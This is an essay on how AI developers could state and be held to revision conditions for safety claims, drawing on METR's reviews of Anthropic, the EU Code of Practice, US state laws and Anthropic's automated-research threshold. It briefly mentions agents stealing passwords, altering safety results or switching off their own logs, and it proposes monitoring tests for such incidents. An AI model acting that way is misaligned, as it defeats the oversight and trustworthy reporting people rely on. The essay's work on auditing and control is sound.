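An auditor can find flaws in a safety argument without relying on a condition for revision. METR did so in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI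 could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. With only the report, it would probably have disagreed, but by then it had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, although the evidence it gave was inadequate.

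An auditor can assess an argument when the developer makes it. If the developer also states a revision condition, the auditor can check six months later whether the developer should have changed its conclusion. This premise is weaker than the original, but it is still a good reason to ask for conditions.

### Thresholds for self-driving cars

Engineers of self-driving vehicles already have a method for naming conditions for revision. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, companies attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety cases. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as written, even if nobody got hurt. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting, distinguishes these indicators from ordinary performance figures. A car's average journey time, for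 example, can get worse without making any part of the safety case false.

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars keep a safe distance from pedestrians. It counts a breach whenever a car passes within a metre of someone at more than 10 miles per hour, and sets the threshold at two breaches per million miles. In a month the fleet drives five million miles and records 17 breaches, when the threshold allows 10. A fleet whose true rate was exactly at the threshold would record 17 or more breaches over that distance only about 3% of the time.

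The company can't reply that its cars didn't hit anyone, because its claim was about distance. It has to find the cause, then fix the cars or make a different claim. Its claims about the brakes and the doors are unaffected, so nobody has to reopen the whole safety case.

AI developers would find some of this harder because they have no equivalent of five million miles of driving for the disasters that worry them most. But they can count near misses, such as the number of times an agent uses a password that nobody gave it. Developers can generally name conditions for revision, and the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked for them.

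### What the EU Code requires

The closest thing to a legal demand for revision conditions is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the developers of the most advanced models, and expected the obligations it covers to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, each signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in the report its view that the model's risks are acceptable. The measure's second point also requires the company to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which are in effect revision conditions.

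Measure 7.6 says what happens next. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or will be.
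- This model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the tests were invalid or the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

To update the report, the company has to repeat its full risk assessment. If it no longer finds the risks acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It must send the AI Office the new report, with a log of what changed and why, within five business days of confirming the update.

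Companies must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". If the company causes the change itself, for example by giving the model a new tool, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so they have to review those reports even if they never notice that a condition has been met.

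The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and the company can redact only what national security law requires. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay, and that version must include the revision conditions.

### How vague an answer would pass

Suppose a company writes: "Our justification would no longer hold if the model's capabilities changed materially, if people used it in materially different ways, or if new evidence showed our assessment to be inaccurate." This paraphrases the examples in Measure 7.6, so the AI Office would learn nothing about the model from it. But it probably satisfies the wording of Measure 7.2, which doesn't require a number, a test or a date.

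The Office would have some grounds for rejecting it. By its own terms, the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. It also requires companies to define risk tiers in advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, which prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. The Office could therefore ask the company to restate its conditions in terms of its own tiers. But the company chooses how much risk each tier allows, so it could set generous limits.

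The Code has one other requirement that makes a company state something that could be proved wrong. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and justify the estimate. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. If a company gave a 5% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and reached it in three months, the Office would have good reason to question its other forecasts.

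### Who can make a developer act

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. CSET describes the incentive to sign as a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support for the Code in 2025, and Meta said it would not sign. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks but doesn't mention revision conditions, so a company outside the Code could argue that it needn't name any.

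The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations under the Act since 2 August 2026, mostly through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company. These powers are strong, but the usefulness of a revision condition still depends on its wording. If a condition paraphrases Measure 7.6, the Office would have to argue about whether it had been met before using them.

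California and New York require less. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a general safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers name revision conditions? | Signatories must, for each model | Only "any criteria" for updating the general framework | Much as in California |
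| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Californian law requires developers to describe "any" criteria for updating their frameworks, so a developer with no such criteria seems to have nothing to describe. The criteria also apply to the framework, so they needn't include anything that would change the developer's conclusion about a particular model.

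SB 53 gives voluntary conditions some legal force, because a developer that puts a definite condition in its framework and then ignores it has broken the law. This also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. The developer can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

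Anthropic has named a numerical condition, and outsiders have checked it. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could produce more dangerous systems faster than anyone can make them safe. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, in October 2024 a model would have crossed the threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A "dramatic acceleration" would also have crossed it, meaning two years of progress in one year, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024.

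Anthropic measured this progress in effective training compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in how well developers use it. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's two conditions for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

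The factor of two remained, but the baseline changed from an average to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate had been 60-fold a year, measured in the old way, doubling the pace would mean a 3,600-fold increase in a year, about three times the old threshold. The requirement about the cause also makes the threshold harder to cross. It may be an improvement, because under the old wording a company could have crossed the threshold by buying a huge number of chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found the new wording harder to parse but fine.

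Anthropic's August report applied the new threshold to its models as of 15 July, one week after the policy took effect. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

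In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation, thought Anthropic had already met it.

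### A threshold inside the margin of error

All three positions can be reasonable, because the policy as Cotra summarises it doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The interval around that figure ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold if crossing it requires a best estimate of at least 2, but it has if the threshold counts as crossed unless Anthropic can show that the figure is below 2.

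The cause is equally hard to establish. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. That was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Brinsa notes that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have made the later improvement look larger than it was.

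A developer can avoid much of this argument by specifying the baseline years, the measurement and the rule for doubtful cases along with the threshold. For an early warning, the sensible rule is to act unless the developer can show that it is below the threshold, because waiting for certainty would make the warning late. Anthropic described the doubling as a potential early warning of a much greater danger, a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in effective compute within a year.

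What happens when the threshold is crossed is also rather mild. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic commits at that point to pursue the relevant goals on its public roadmap. In the August report, Anthropic listed the measures it planned to finish by then:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
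- central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems
- systematic alignment assessments that include looking inside the models and attacking its own methods of assessment
- internal testers who find more ways round its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programmes do

An auditor could check whether each of these exists, though the requirement to be "ambitious" would be hard to fail. None of them makes the threshold a point at which Anthropic must stop or slow its research.

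The number was still useful. If Anthropic had claimed only that AI made its research "significantly faster", METR could have agreed and said no more. Because the threshold was a twofold speedup, METR could say that Anthropic might already be over it, and readers could notice when the company changed its position from "not yet" in August to "may imminently" in November.

### What auditors can see and publish

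Few outsiders could have checked the figure of 1.97. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor got access to the unreleased models. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Readers got much less evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

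So outsiders can see whether a condition has come about if the developer lets them in, and the public then mostly has to take their word for it. The terms vary a good deal between reviews:

- For its 2025 METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.
- For the October 2026 misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.
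- For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended on what was missing.
- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and METR stated that the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the report.

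The right to disclose redactions matters because, without it, readers can't tell a complete review from one whose worst finding has been removed. Anthropic has since announced, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. That would be a large improvement, but Anthropic could freely withdraw the arrangement.

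A regulator can demand evidence without being invited. Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office all the test results that bear on a model's risks, along with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and more if the Office asks. The Office should usually ask for more, because if a model misbehaved in 5% of its runs, five random transcripts would have only a 23% chance of including an example, whereas 60 would have a 95% chance. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows.

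### Objections to fixed conditions

A list of conditions for revision can be useful even though nobody can list every danger in advance. No condition that Anthropic wrote in February would have covered the missing filters on its contractors' conversations, because it hadn't thought to look there. The EU Code also requires an update after a serious incident that nobody foresaw. A developer could go further and treat any serious surprise as evidence against its claim to have considered the main risks.

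A fixed threshold also gives the developer a reason to keep the score below it. Anthropic's August report used CoBench, an internal benchmark that measures how often a model can find the root cause of research problems Anthropic has already solved. Anthropic thought a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Since Anthropic chooses the problems and does the scoring, an outsider would have difficulty telling whether a score of 84% was accurate or had been kept below the threshold. Auditors can make such manipulation harder by keeping some of the problems secret, having someone else score the answers, and relying on several measures that a developer couldn't easily lower at the same time.

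Mowshowitz expects developers to ignore their thresholds in both directions. If a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way round it. If a model seems dangerous but stays below the threshold, he expects the company to act as though the model had crossed it. This extra caution is welcome, but he wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because he expects them to rationalise when they are rushing to release a model.

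**Confidentiality is a weaker objection to revision conditions than to full publication.** An auditor can confirm that a measurement crossed a threshold without revealing how the company obtained it. If the threshold itself is sensitive, the developer can give it to the auditor in a sealed document and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, so that anyone who later sees the document can check that nobody has altered it. In August, the public would have learned more from even a one-word answer to "can you rule out a factor of two?" than it did from "not yet by a factor of 2". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. Both points seem fair, and a yes-or-no answer would largely protect those details.

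The last difficulty is that developers can rewrite their conditions. Anthropic's published version history and its July policy show five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The May version revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with many of these updates, so anyone can compare the wording. Some policies also include a way out from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discusses "escape clauses" that let a company drop a commitment if a rival that hasn't made one is close to building a more capable model.

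Forbidding all changes would be silly, since early thresholds are often badly worded and people learn from using them. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a result is pending. An auditor could insist on this by reporting each result under both the old wording and the new one until the next model arrives. If Anthropic had reported both in August, readers could have seen whether the choice of baseline affected the verdict.

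An auditor with no legal powers can also refuse to endorse a conclusion that has no conditions for revision. The refusal matters to a developer only if customers, investors or regulators care about the endorsement, and the developer can usually look for a more lenient auditor. In April, Anthropic made this somewhat harder for its managers by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. The trust can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one of the August report.

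### Rewriting a vague claim

Imagine that a developer makes this claim: "We closely monitor the AI agents we use internally, and we will revisit our approach if circumstances change materially." Almost nothing could prove it wrong. An auditor could ask the developer to replace it with this:

| Part of the claim | New wording |
|---|---|
| Observable | Our monitoring will flag staged incidents, in which an agent appears to steal passwords, alter safety results or switch off its own logs, within 24 hours. |
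| Threshold | It will catch at least 90% on average. If it misses 18 or more out of 100, we will withdraw the claim. |
| Date | The test will run from 1 January to 30 June 2027. |
| Observer | An outside auditor will stage the incidents at times we don't know, count the misses and publish the number by 10 July. |
| Consequence | If we withdraw the claim, no agent will change training code or data without a person's approval until we pass a fresh test. |

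If each incident is an independent trial, a monitor that catches 90% would miss 18 or more only about 1% of the time, so its developer is unlikely to fail the test by bad luck. A monitor that catches only 70% would fail more than 99% of the time, but one that catches 80% would fail only about 73% of the time. An auditor could stage more incidents to detect that monitor more reliably.

After a bad result, the developer might still say that the staged incidents were unrealistic, and a critic might say so after a good one. Both should therefore review the types of incident before January and put any objections in writing. The auditor can then change the incident types where an objection has merit, and anyone who raises a new objection in July will have to explain why they didn't think of it earlier. The developer should also have to withdraw the claim at once if a customer or a journalist discovers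 serious misconduct by one of these agents before the monitoring does, however well the monitoring is doing in the staged test.
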